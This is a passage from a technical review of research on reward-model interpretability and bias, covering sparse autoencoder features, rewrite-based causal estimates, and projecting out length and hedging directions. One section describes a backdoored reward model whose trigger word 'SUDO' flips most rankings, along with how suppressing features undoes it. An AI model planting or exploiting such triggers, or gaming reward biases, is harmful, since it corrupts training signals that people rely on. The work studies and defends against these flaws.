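In *SAFER* (2026, first released in July 2025), Shi, Xie and colleagues analyze a trained reward model without changing its design. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the hidden states three quarters of the way up each network.

To find safety features, they added up each feature's activation over all preferred responses (h⁺) and over all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

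s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. With C = 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets 200/500, or 0.4. A feature with totals of 3 and 1 gets only 0.02, although the ratio between its totals is the same. GPT-4o then rated the top features' relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that got a 5. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 per cent of the time.

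Agreement about relevance doesn't guarantee that a description is right. The top feature, number 1472, has s = 0.59, so it is much more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, which the reward model's training data is unlikely to favour. The feature is probably active when a response discusses harmful material in order to refuse or criticise it, so GPT-4o identified the topic but mistook the stance, which is what matters for a reward model.

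Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by using them to select training data. For each comparison, they measured how strongly each response activated the safe features relative to the unsafe ones, then subtracted the rejected response's value from the preferred response's. They swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in the comparisons with the largest differences and trained a new reward model on the altered data. The table shows the results for the smaller model on *RewardBench*.

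| Labels swapped | Comparisons chosen by | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | sparse features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | reward model's score gap | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| 0.5% | chance | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 5% | sparse features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 5% | reward model's score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% | chance | 92.8 | 84.1 |

Swapping about 500 of 102,000 labels lowered the safety score by nine points and barely changed the chat score. In the larger model, safety fell from 94.9 to 86.9 with 0.5 per cent of labels swapped and to 75.1 with 5 per cent, while chat stayed above 90. Choosing comparisons by score gap lowered performance generally, probably because the largest gaps include many cases where one response is simply better written.

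Cleaning the data helped much less. Removing the 4 per cent of comparisons with the lowest safety differences raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. The safety part of *RewardBench* has 740 prompts, so the smaller model's gain is about 14 prompts. Removing comparisons at random gave that model scores from 91.2 to 93.0, a spread almost as wide as the gain. Still, removing comparisons selected by features worked better than removing them at random in both models at all five amounts tested, so the improvement is probably real.

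These results show that the features can pick out the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety. They don't show that the original reward model's score depends on the features, because Shi and colleagues never changed a feature's activation or the head. A language model asked to find the comparisons with the clearest refusals might select much the same data without access to the reward model's internals. The two rival methods in the table don't look for safety, so comparing against them doesn't rule this out.

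Sometimes a feature correlates with reward for an uninteresting reason. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected passages of a language model's reasoning that had received high or low rewards in reinforcement learning, and trained an autoencoder on the activations. Its features separated the two groups with a silhouette score of 0.79 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.01 for a general-purpose autoencoder trained without the rewards. But further checks showed that most of the separation came from whether the passage contained a finished solution, rather than from the quality of the reasoning.

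### A small head on a frozen language model

Correlation can be enough if the only aim is to build a reward model that takes little compute to train. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses existing published autoencoders. It compares how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses, then selects the 128 features with the largest margin for preferred responses and the 128 with the largest margin for rejected ones. It takes the dot product of the response's hidden state with each of these 256 feature directions, and a small nonlinear network computes the score from the results.

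This network has about 130,000 weights, and SparseRM trains less than 1 per cent as many parameters as an ordinary reward model. With only 1,000 labelled examples per task, SparseRM had the highest accuracy on truthfulness of the reward models tested, and it beat most of them on two safety datasets. The other reward models learned from the same small samples, so the result is only weak evidence of how SparseRM would compare with them if all had plenty of data.

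SparseRM is harder to interpret than SARM, even though it uses fewer features. Its head is nonlinear, so the effect of one input depends on the other 255, and no feature has a single weight. Each input is a dot product with a feature's direction rather than the feature's activation, and it can be large even when the autoencoder counts the feature as inactive, because many of the dictionary's directions overlap. The 256 directions are known to correlate with preference, but it would take separate tests to find out how each one affects the score.

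### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

Saying that a reward model relies on feature 1472 implies that the feature is part of the reward model. If a second autoencoder trained on the same model didn't find it, the feature might be more a product of the first autoencoder. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often features recur. They trained autoencoders on up to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder pattern and its decoder direction both matched those of the same reference feature, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. These are the figures for the language model Gemma 2 2B.

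| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK | Recovered, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of the TopK rule, and ReLU is the older design with a penalty on total activation. By 25 million tokens, both types reconstructed the hidden states nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the individual features are reproducible. Weakly matched features can even respond to different topics. For example, one feature that responded to the word "average" was matched to one in the reference that responded to mathematical formatting.

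These runs vary the amount of data but not the random starting weights, so they may make reproducibility look better than it is. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Earlier work that they summarise varied the starting weights and found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn substantially different features. A 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that vary between runs carry little information and tend to fall within groups of directions that do recur. Two runs may therefore identify the same region of the hidden space but divide it into different features.

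None of this work used reward models, but autoencoders trained on reward models are unlikely to be more stable. SARM's autoencoder was trained on roughly 50 million hidden states, the amount at which Ghosh and colleagues recovered 29 per cent of features with a similar design. Results that depend on a group of features, such as the data selection in *SAFER*, should hold up better with a different autoencoder than a claim about a single feature. Researchers could check such a claim fairly easily by training a second autoencoder and looking for the same feature.

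The problem also affects studies that count how many features survive a change to the model. In *InfoRM* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues proposed reward models with an information bottleneck, a narrow internal stage that is penalised during training for keeping information that doesn't help predict preferences. The penalty should remove spurious features. In *Compression at a Cost* (2026), Liu and Shukla tested this on reward models trained for safety, using one set of sparse autoencoders before the bottleneck and another after it. The features they classed as spurious disappeared entirely, but safety features also became weaker. Even with the best penalty setting, the average *RewardBench* score was lower than that of standard reward models.

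The lower benchmark score is a drawback however one interprets the features. Whether the spurious features disappeared completely is less certain, because the autoencoders before and after the bottleneck learned separate dictionaries. A feature can be missing from the second dictionary because the information is gone or because the autoencoder divided the space differently. A probe trained to detect a property such as response length after the bottleneck could show which explanation is right. Even if the information is still there, the head may give it no weight, in which case it would do no harm.

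### Preferences that flip

The strongest evidence that a reward model's ranking depends on particular sparse features comes from deliberately provoked errors. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich took pairs of responses that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them until the ranking reversed. They used three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o rewrote the words to which the score was most sensitive, for up to 15 rounds, without changing the meaning.
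- The researchers added a warning to the better response, such as that it might be misleading, and an endorsement to the worse one.
- For a reward model that had been deliberately corrupted in training, they inserted its trigger word, "SUDO", into the prompt.

On a harmlessness dataset, rewording reversed 41 per cent of the correct rankings of a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the added sentences reversed 36 per cent. The trigger word reversed 92.5 per cent of the corrupted model's correct rankings. These rates come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would change a ranking. Whether the added sentences preserve the meaning is also debatable, because a reader might reasonably think less of an answer that ends by warning that it is unreliable.

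The researchers trained an autoencoder on layer 12 of each reward model and found the 200 features that had increased most in activation because of the changes. They then set these features to almost zero and checked whether the correct ranking returned. For the corrupted model, they repeated this with 200 random features. The table gives the percentage of reversed pairs that returned to the correct order.

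| Cause of the reversal | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Added sentences | 50.4 | 27.0 |
| Trigger word | 95.1 | 14.1 |

The selected features clearly help cause the trigger word's effect. Suppressing them restored nearly all the rankings, while suppressing random features restored few, and both left about 96 per cent of unaltered pairs in the right order. The selected features account for only part of the added sentences' effect.

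For rewording, the choice of features made no difference. Random features probably did so well because of how the pairs were generated. GPT-4o stopped rewriting as soon as the ranking reversed, so many pairs would have had almost equal scores, and nearly any disturbance could restore the original ranking. Without random features as a control, a recovery rate of 35 per cent would have looked like evidence that the researchers had found the features responsible.

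Suppressing features also reduced the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen3, from 83 to about 60 per cent on *RewardBench 2*. Part of this loss may come from the autoencoder rather than from suppressing the chosen features, because the method replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error.

A less invasive repair leaves the hidden state unchanged and adds a learned correction to the final score, calculated as a weighted sum of all the features. In the corrupted model, this restored 92 per cent of the rankings reversed by added sentences, but only 21 per cent of those reversed by the trigger word. The features therefore contain enough information to correct many errors. But the correction is in effect a second head with its own weights, so it doesn't show which features the original score depended on.

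The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise altered pairs. For reworded pairs in the Skywork model, a classifier using sparse features was right 94.6 per cent of the time, and one using the ordinary hidden states 50.9 per cent, no better than guessing. They attribute the difference to the autoencoder's ability to separate stable features from unstable ones. But the autoencoder processed each token before the researchers averaged over the response, so a feature active at a single word could still affect the classifier's input. They averaged the ordinary hidden states directly, which may have obscured the same signal. Testing an autoencoder with random weights would show how much of the advantage comes from this order. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, the sparse classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, so it had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

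## Rewriting responses to find what changes the score

A language model can write thousands of minimal pairs by changing one attribute of each response, such as its length or tone, although changing only one attribute is hard. Researchers can then test far more examples than the few hand-written pairs in Nadaf's bias probes.

### Why existing responses mislead

The easiest method is to compare existing responses without editing them. A researcher sorts a few thousand responses into those with an attribute and those without it, then subtracts one group's average score from the other's. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025; first released in October 2024) explains why this naive estimate goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model ignores sentiment but takes 2 points off any response with typos. In a set of film reviews, 60 per cent of the negative ones and 10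 per cent of the positive ones contain typos. The negative reviews lose 1.2 points on average and the positive ones 0.2, so the model seems to reward positive sentiment by 1 point. Collecting more reviews of the same kind won't help, because typos will still confound the comparison.

Researchers want to know the average treatment effect, which is the average change in score when the attribute goes from absent to present and everything else stays fixed. They can't measure this directly from a dataset, because each response exists in only one version, with the attribute or without it.

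A language model can write the changed version of a response. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a response longer or more positive and change nothing else, but it made other changes too. For example, it nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which trains reward models on such rewrites, describes perfect rewrites as unattainable and uses approximations.

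These extra changes can look like an effect of the attribute. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, a language model changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. They argue that without a baseline, this figure doesn't show any special sensitivity to gender, because every edit also alters the wording, and models react to wording.

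### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues get their baseline by asking GPT-4o to rewrite its own rewrite, switching the attribute back. They tested this on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, which created a strong confounder. One review went through these versions:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
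|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite: "Great to see some of my favorite stars" | no | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model gave lower scores to responses that start with a vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0, because GPT-4o has cleaned up both.

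The general argument splits the score into two parts. Let f(1) and f(0) be the part that depends on the attribute, when present and when absent, along with everything the rewriter leaves alone. Let g(s) be the part that depends on side features s, such as typos, that the rewriter may change. For a response that starts with the attribute, the three scores are

original = f(1) + g(s₀)

first rewrite = f(0) + g(s₁)

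second rewrite = f(1) + g(s₂)

The original's score minus the first rewrite's score is f(1) − f(0) + g(s₀) − g(s₁), which includes the effect of GPT-4o's other edits. The second rewrite's score minus the first's is f(1) − f(0) + g(s₂) − g(s₁). If s₁ and s₂ come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average, leaving only the attribute's effect, f(1) − f(0).

This proof assumes that the rewriter leaves the same mix of side features whichever way it switches the attribute, and that the effect of those features on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. The second assumption fails if, say, a typo lowers the score more in a formal letter than in a chatty one. The first is the bigger worry, because asking for a longer answer tends to add facts and asking for a shorter one tends to remove some. The number of facts then rises and falls with length in both rewrites, and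 the method counts the effect of the facts as an effect of length.

Some attributes also don't apply to every response. When Reber and colleagues switched the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the result was a question about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". They checked samples by eye and avoided datasets where the attribute often didn't apply, but they acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

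### Does the correction work?

In the vowel test, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelt words and scored the reviews with FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3. As that share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

They then measured how much length affects a sentiment classifier's score, an effect that should also be near zero. They selected reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. As the correlation increased, the naive estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate didn't change.

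In a third test, on helpfulness, a single rewrite did almost as well as two, possibly because the errors from tidying cancelled out. According to the formulas, tidying lowers the single-rewrite estimate for responses that start with the attribute and raises it for responses that start without it, so the errors cancel if the two groups are equally large and equally untidy. The second rewrite matters most when one group has more to fix than the other.

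For leading reward models, the naive method estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. The eight randomly chosen answers they print with ArmoRM's scores are consistent with this. The longer version scores an average of 0.019 points higher with one rewrite and 0.002 points higher with two.

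The size of the change also matters. If the long answers in a dataset average 300 words more than the short ones and a rewrite adds only 50, the rewrite should change the score by less than the gap between long and short answers, even if every added word raises the score. Estimating the effect per added word would be a fairer test of whether the bias is real.

### Asking people about the same pairs

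RATE measures what a reward model responds to, but not whether it should respond to it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs of responses that differed in one of five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. There were 100 pairs for each attribute, and three people chose the response they preferred in each pair. They then compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data.

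The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. A second panel of three people would also disagree with the first on some pairs, so not all of the 39.4 per cent is the models' error. The direction of the disagreement is more informative, because having more of an attribute correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

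A reward model's strong preference may not be a mistake if people share it. The reward models in the study had their strongest preference for lists, choosing the version with a list in 89.5 per cent of pairs. People usually chose the list too, and the models disagreed with them on only 12.6 per cent of these pairs. In the sycophancy test, people chose the flattering version in about half of pairs, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it in about 75 to 85 per cent.

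Some of these preferences may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one response used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4 per cent, so the reward models seem to have turned a weak preference for it in the data into a strong one.

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add an attribute to responses that annotators had already rejected, then trained the reward models to keep preferring the other response. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the *RewardBench* score hardly changed. The average hides large differences:

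| Attribute | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

In the new training pairs, the attribute appears only in the worse response, so the reward model learns to always penalize it. This helped with vagueness, which the models had overvalued. But they had already valued lists and flattery no more than humans do, so the training made them value these too little.

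### Finding attributes nobody listed

Testing an attribute by rewriting responses requires someone to name the attribute first. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used a list of 15, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o made the preferred response worse on one attribute, or the other response better, and the researchers checked whether the ranking flipped. In their example, a student asks for advice about exams. Making the preferred answer vague lowered its score without changing the ranking, but making it encourage cheating flipped the ranking. Whether a ranking flips also depends on how close the original scores were, so flips alone are a rough measure of an attribute's effect.

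He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, replaced the list with a language model that reads two responses and proposes reasons why one scored higher, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." Each reason has to pass two tests:

1. Add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response. The score should rise.
2. Remove it from the higher-scoring response. The score should fall.

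He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then generated several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, tested them, and trained the explainer to favour those that passed both tests. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, for an explainer built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork (1.7B) | RM-Mistral-7B |
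|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Explainer before feedback | 32 | 27 | 38 |
| Explainer after feedback | 48 | 41 | 43 |

The feedback clearly helped. A different language model did the editing in the final tests, so the explainer had not just learned what works with one editor. But even in the best result, only 48 per cent of the explanations succeeded.

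The 48 per cent pass rate is also hard to judge because any rise or fall counts, however small. An explanation whose edits moved the score at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. The older method passed the add test on FsfairX only 27 per cent of the time, when chance would give about 50. Many of its attributes probably failed for a reason other than irrelevance, such as being too broad to add with a small edit. If so, the explainer's lead comes partly from describing things that are easier to edit. Pass rates for irrelevant edits would give the missing baseline.

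He et al. compare each rewrite with the original, without RATE's second rewrite. They test in both directions, adding the supposed reason for a higher score to the weaker response and removing it from the better one. This gives some protection, because an editor that always improves the text would fail the removal test. It doesn't help if additions tend to improve a response and removals tend to damage it. In one example, the supposed reason is that the better response asks which type of wave the user means. The weaker response ended with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The editor replaced that question with the clarifying one, and the score rose by 2.5 points. Removing the clarifying question from the better response lowered its score by only 0.3 points, so much of the rise may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

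### The biases it found

To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept the explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 grouped and filtered these explanations into six biases. The examples show how each bias could change the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

| Bias | Example |
|---|---|
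| Padding | repeats the same point "in other words" |
| Polished style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%." |
| Repeating the user's details | mentions the earlier accuracy of 68% first |
| Broader scope | brings in precision and recall |
| Assertiveness | "You should expect around 70% accuracy." |
| Precise uncertainty | adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

Each bias may rest on just a few examples, because only pairs on which the reward model and people disagreed could contribute. Two of the biases, assertiveness and precise uncertainty, are also nearly opposite. A separate list of 15 general preferences has the same problem, since it includes one for answers without digression and another for answers with broader background. Both can hold on different prompts, but they don't predict a score unless we know which prompts each applies to.

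Showing steps usually makes a response better, but it can also raise the score of a wrong answer. In one printed example, two responses try to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, for which the correct answer is v = −1. One gives v = 4, and the other works step by step to v = 24. RM-Mistral-7B scored the step-by-step response 2.4 points higher, and removing the steps lowered that response's score by 3.6 points.

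He and colleagues then fine-tuned each reward model on 1,056 to 1,622 comparisons. In half of them, GPT-4o had added one of the biases to the worse response. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on the same number of ordinary comparisons. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test whether superficial tricks affect a reward model's scores.

| Test | Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
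|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| | RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| | Skywork (1.7B) | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The targeted data did best every time, and scores on a general benchmark changed by less than 2 points. But on RewardHackBench, ordinary data produced 60 to 70 per cent of the improvement. JudgeBiasBench gives the clearest evidence that the discovered biases matter, because ordinary data produced only a third of the gain there for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral-7B. The newer Skywork model gained little from either kind of data.

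### Shortcuts in text classifiers

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches classifiers for shortcuts that nobody listed in advance. The researchers give GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels and ask for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. One line checks whether a sentence contains "never", "no" or "not". The code can be run on the whole dataset to find the patterns that go with a particular label. Each pattern must then show the same association on held-out data.

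This establishes a correlation in the data, but the classifier may not use it. To test whether it does, GPT-4o edits the pattern out of an example without changing its correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label reliably drops by more than 3 percentage points, the pattern counts as a shortcut. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right label.

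Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that such classifiers treat shared words as a sign that one sentence implies the other, and negation as a sign that it contradicts the other. The search found both shortcuts without being given them. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns the search selected, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on six.

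The remaining pattern had the strongest association with a label of all ten, but removing it had no statistically significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that strong correlations in the data needn't affect the model. The evidence for that is thin, because they had only 27 usable examples and removing the pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing negation (7.9). Film reviews are a better illustration. Words such as "terrible" strongly predict the label there, but none of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect, presumably because the rest of the review still made the sentiment clear.

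They also ran the search on *RewardBench 2* without testing a reward model. An odds ratio of 6.4 in the table means the odds of being in the named group are 6.4 times as high for responses with the pattern as for responses without it.

| Category | Pattern in the response | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | apologetic words | preferred | 25.5 |
| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 |
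| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.1 |
| Ties | names a Harry Potter house | preferred | 3.6 |
| Factuality | section headings | preferred | 2.8 |

These patterns are properties of the benchmark, although Ravuru and Srivastava describe them as known biases of reward models. The length pattern is even the reverse of the usual complaint, because the long responses in the Focus category are the rejected ones. A reward model that overvalued length would therefore score lower there. A model that simply gave apologies high scores would do well on Safety, so a high score in that category is weak evidence that a model recognises harm. In the category on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

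### From the text to the model

A good rewrite shows that a change in the text causes a change in the score, but not how the model computes that change. A reward model could favour longer answers because it tracks length or because it detects elaboration, and the same rewrites might raise its score either way. Someone who wants to correct the bias inside the model, as *One Bias After Another* does, has to find the relevant direction in its activations. Rewrites can help with this too, because two rewrites of the same response differ in far fewer ways than the *RewardBench* pairs that Nadaf patched, so they would make better inputs for patching or for finding sparse features.

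Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how the effects they measure carry over to a policy trained on the score. Their method can separately estimate the effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it and the effect of removing it from responses that have it, and the two can differ a lot. A policy mostly raises its score by adding things, so the effect of adding an attribute is more relevant for predicting what the policy will learn.

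Rewriting responses can't determine whether an attribute is spurious. Bharadwaj and colleagues decide that by majority vote among three people, He and colleagues use existing human labels and GPT-5.5, and Ravuru and Srivastava use GPT-4o's judgment of what a task logically requires. These standards can conflict. GPT-4o could reasonably call a bulleted list a surface pattern, but most people preferred the lists. People can also be wrong, since about half of them chose the flattering answer. A developer who wants a reward model to resist flattery has to overrule those votes and count a closer match with human preferences as a failure.

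## Removing a bias from a trained reward model

Retraining a reward model on rewritten responses can reduce a bias, but each new bias needs new data and another training run. It takes less work to find the direction in the hidden state that carries the bias and delete it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tried this on five open reward models. Four are recent: one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), built on Llama 3.1, and three second-generation Skywork models, built on Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen3. The fifth dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small relative of BERT.

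### Projecting out a direction

To find a direction for verbosity, Fein and colleagues collected the final hidden states of verbose and concise answers to the same questions. As Nadaf did for his six concepts, they took the average difference and scaled it to length one:

p = (mean h of verbose answers − mean h of concise answers) / length of this difference

This is called a difference-of-means probe. They then subtracted each hidden state's component along p:

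h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, nothing is left along p. Researchers call this null-space projection. The unchanged reward head then scores h′ instead of h.

Suppose the hidden state has only two entries, w = (2, 1) and b = 0.

| Answer | h | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (5, 0) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct, verbose | (8, 4) | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong, verbose | (6, 4) | 16 | 2.4 |

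The two correct answers differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). For the verbose correct answer, p·h = 8, and subtracting 8p leaves (3.2, −2.4), which scores 4. The concise correct answer projects to the same vector. The wrong answer scored 6 points higher than the concise correct one before the projection and scores 1.6 points lower after it.

With a linear head, the same result can be had without touching the hidden states:

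w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) = [w − α(w·p)p]·h

Projecting p out of every hidden state therefore gives exactly the same scores as replacing the head's weights with w′ = w − α(w·p)p, which means changing a few thousand numbers once. In the example, w′ = (0.8, −0.6), and its dot product with (8, 4) is again 4.

The new head's sensitivity to the direction is w′·p = (1 − α)(w·p). At α = 1 this is zero, whether the reward model originally rewarded or penalised the property. If α is above 1, the sign flips, so a reward becomes a penalty. The edit is the same for every prompt, so it can't weaken a preference in one context and keep it in another.

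### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and they kept one right solution and one wrong one. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote the right solutions more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model preferred the right solution to the wrong one.

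| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Verbose: before | Verbose: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6B) | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen (8B) | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI (8B) | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama (8B) | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa has the classic length bias, a preference for long answers. It can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they are equally long, and its 83.7 per cent comes from length alone. The newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now often choose a wrong solution over a correct but wordy one. The projection reduces both biases, as the formula predicts, though the change for Skywork-Llama is not statistically significant.

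Part of this success follows from the method itself. Subtracting the difference of means makes the average verbose and concise answers identical in the data used for the probe, so the gap should also shrink on similar maths problems. Only the verbose solutions are rewrites, so the "length" direction may also capture the difference between rewritten and original text, a problem that Reber and colleagues solved by rewriting twice.

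The results on other data are mixed. On *RewardBench 2*, the projection reduced the rank correlation between DeBERTa's score and response length from 0.611 to 0.067. In the other four models, the correlation was already positive, between 0.27 and 0.47, and the projection raised it slightly (from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI). Fein and colleagues interpret this rise as correcting the overcorrection. But a positive correlation is not evidence of a length penalty, so the overcorrection may be limited to material like school maths.

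Best-of-n selection is closer to how developers use reward models. With 64 solutions per maths problem, removing the length direction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length within a problem from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of problems for which the top-scoring solution was correct rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. On general instructions, with a new length direction computed from long and short responses, a language model judge that adjusts for length slightly favoured the selections made after removal for four reward models, but favoured the original selections for AllenAI.

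The same experiment shows why the correlation has to be measured within each prompt. An older method by Huang and colleagues fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. On the general instructions, it cut the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

### Hedging and stated confidence

The hedging probe compares "The answer is 12" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12." On four sets of multiple-choice questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with a loss of 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer models. After the projection, no model lost more than 1.8 points.

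A reward model can reasonably penalise hedging when the answer is correct, because a direct correct answer is better than a hedged one. But the models also scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 2.4 per cent of the time before the projection and 47.1 per cent after it.

The projection also uncovered a useful signal in the hidden state, evidently about the model's own uncertainty, that a blanket preference for directness had masked. Before the projection, Skywork-Llama preferred the direct version of a correct MMLU answer about 99 per cent of the time, whether or not it could answer the question. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version 65.4 per cent of the time when it could answer and 33.7 per cent when it couldn't.

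Deleting the hedging direction can remove much more from the score than the effect of hedging. In one Skywork model, it shrank the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses on *RewardBench 2* from 20.2 points to 5.2, although accuracy hardly changed. The smaller gap still matters in training, because the optimal policy depends on the score divided by the KL penalty coefficient β. A developer who kept the same β would restrain the policy almost four times as strongly.

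Projecting out a bias direction at full strength is sometimes too much. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label scored highest. They then measured the rank correlation between that label and whether the reward model could identify the correct answer, which is high for a well-calibrated model. They projected out the directions for the labels at three strengths.

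| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen (8B) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6B) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI (8B) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama (8B) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full projection doubled the calibration of the larger Skywork-Qwen model but more than halved that of both Llama-based models, which were the best calibrated to begin with. Their scores probably favoured "high" more strongly for answers the models could identify as correct. If that difference lies along the same direction as the bias, the projection removes both. Choosing α therefore requires testing each reward model on questions with known answers.

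### Answer order

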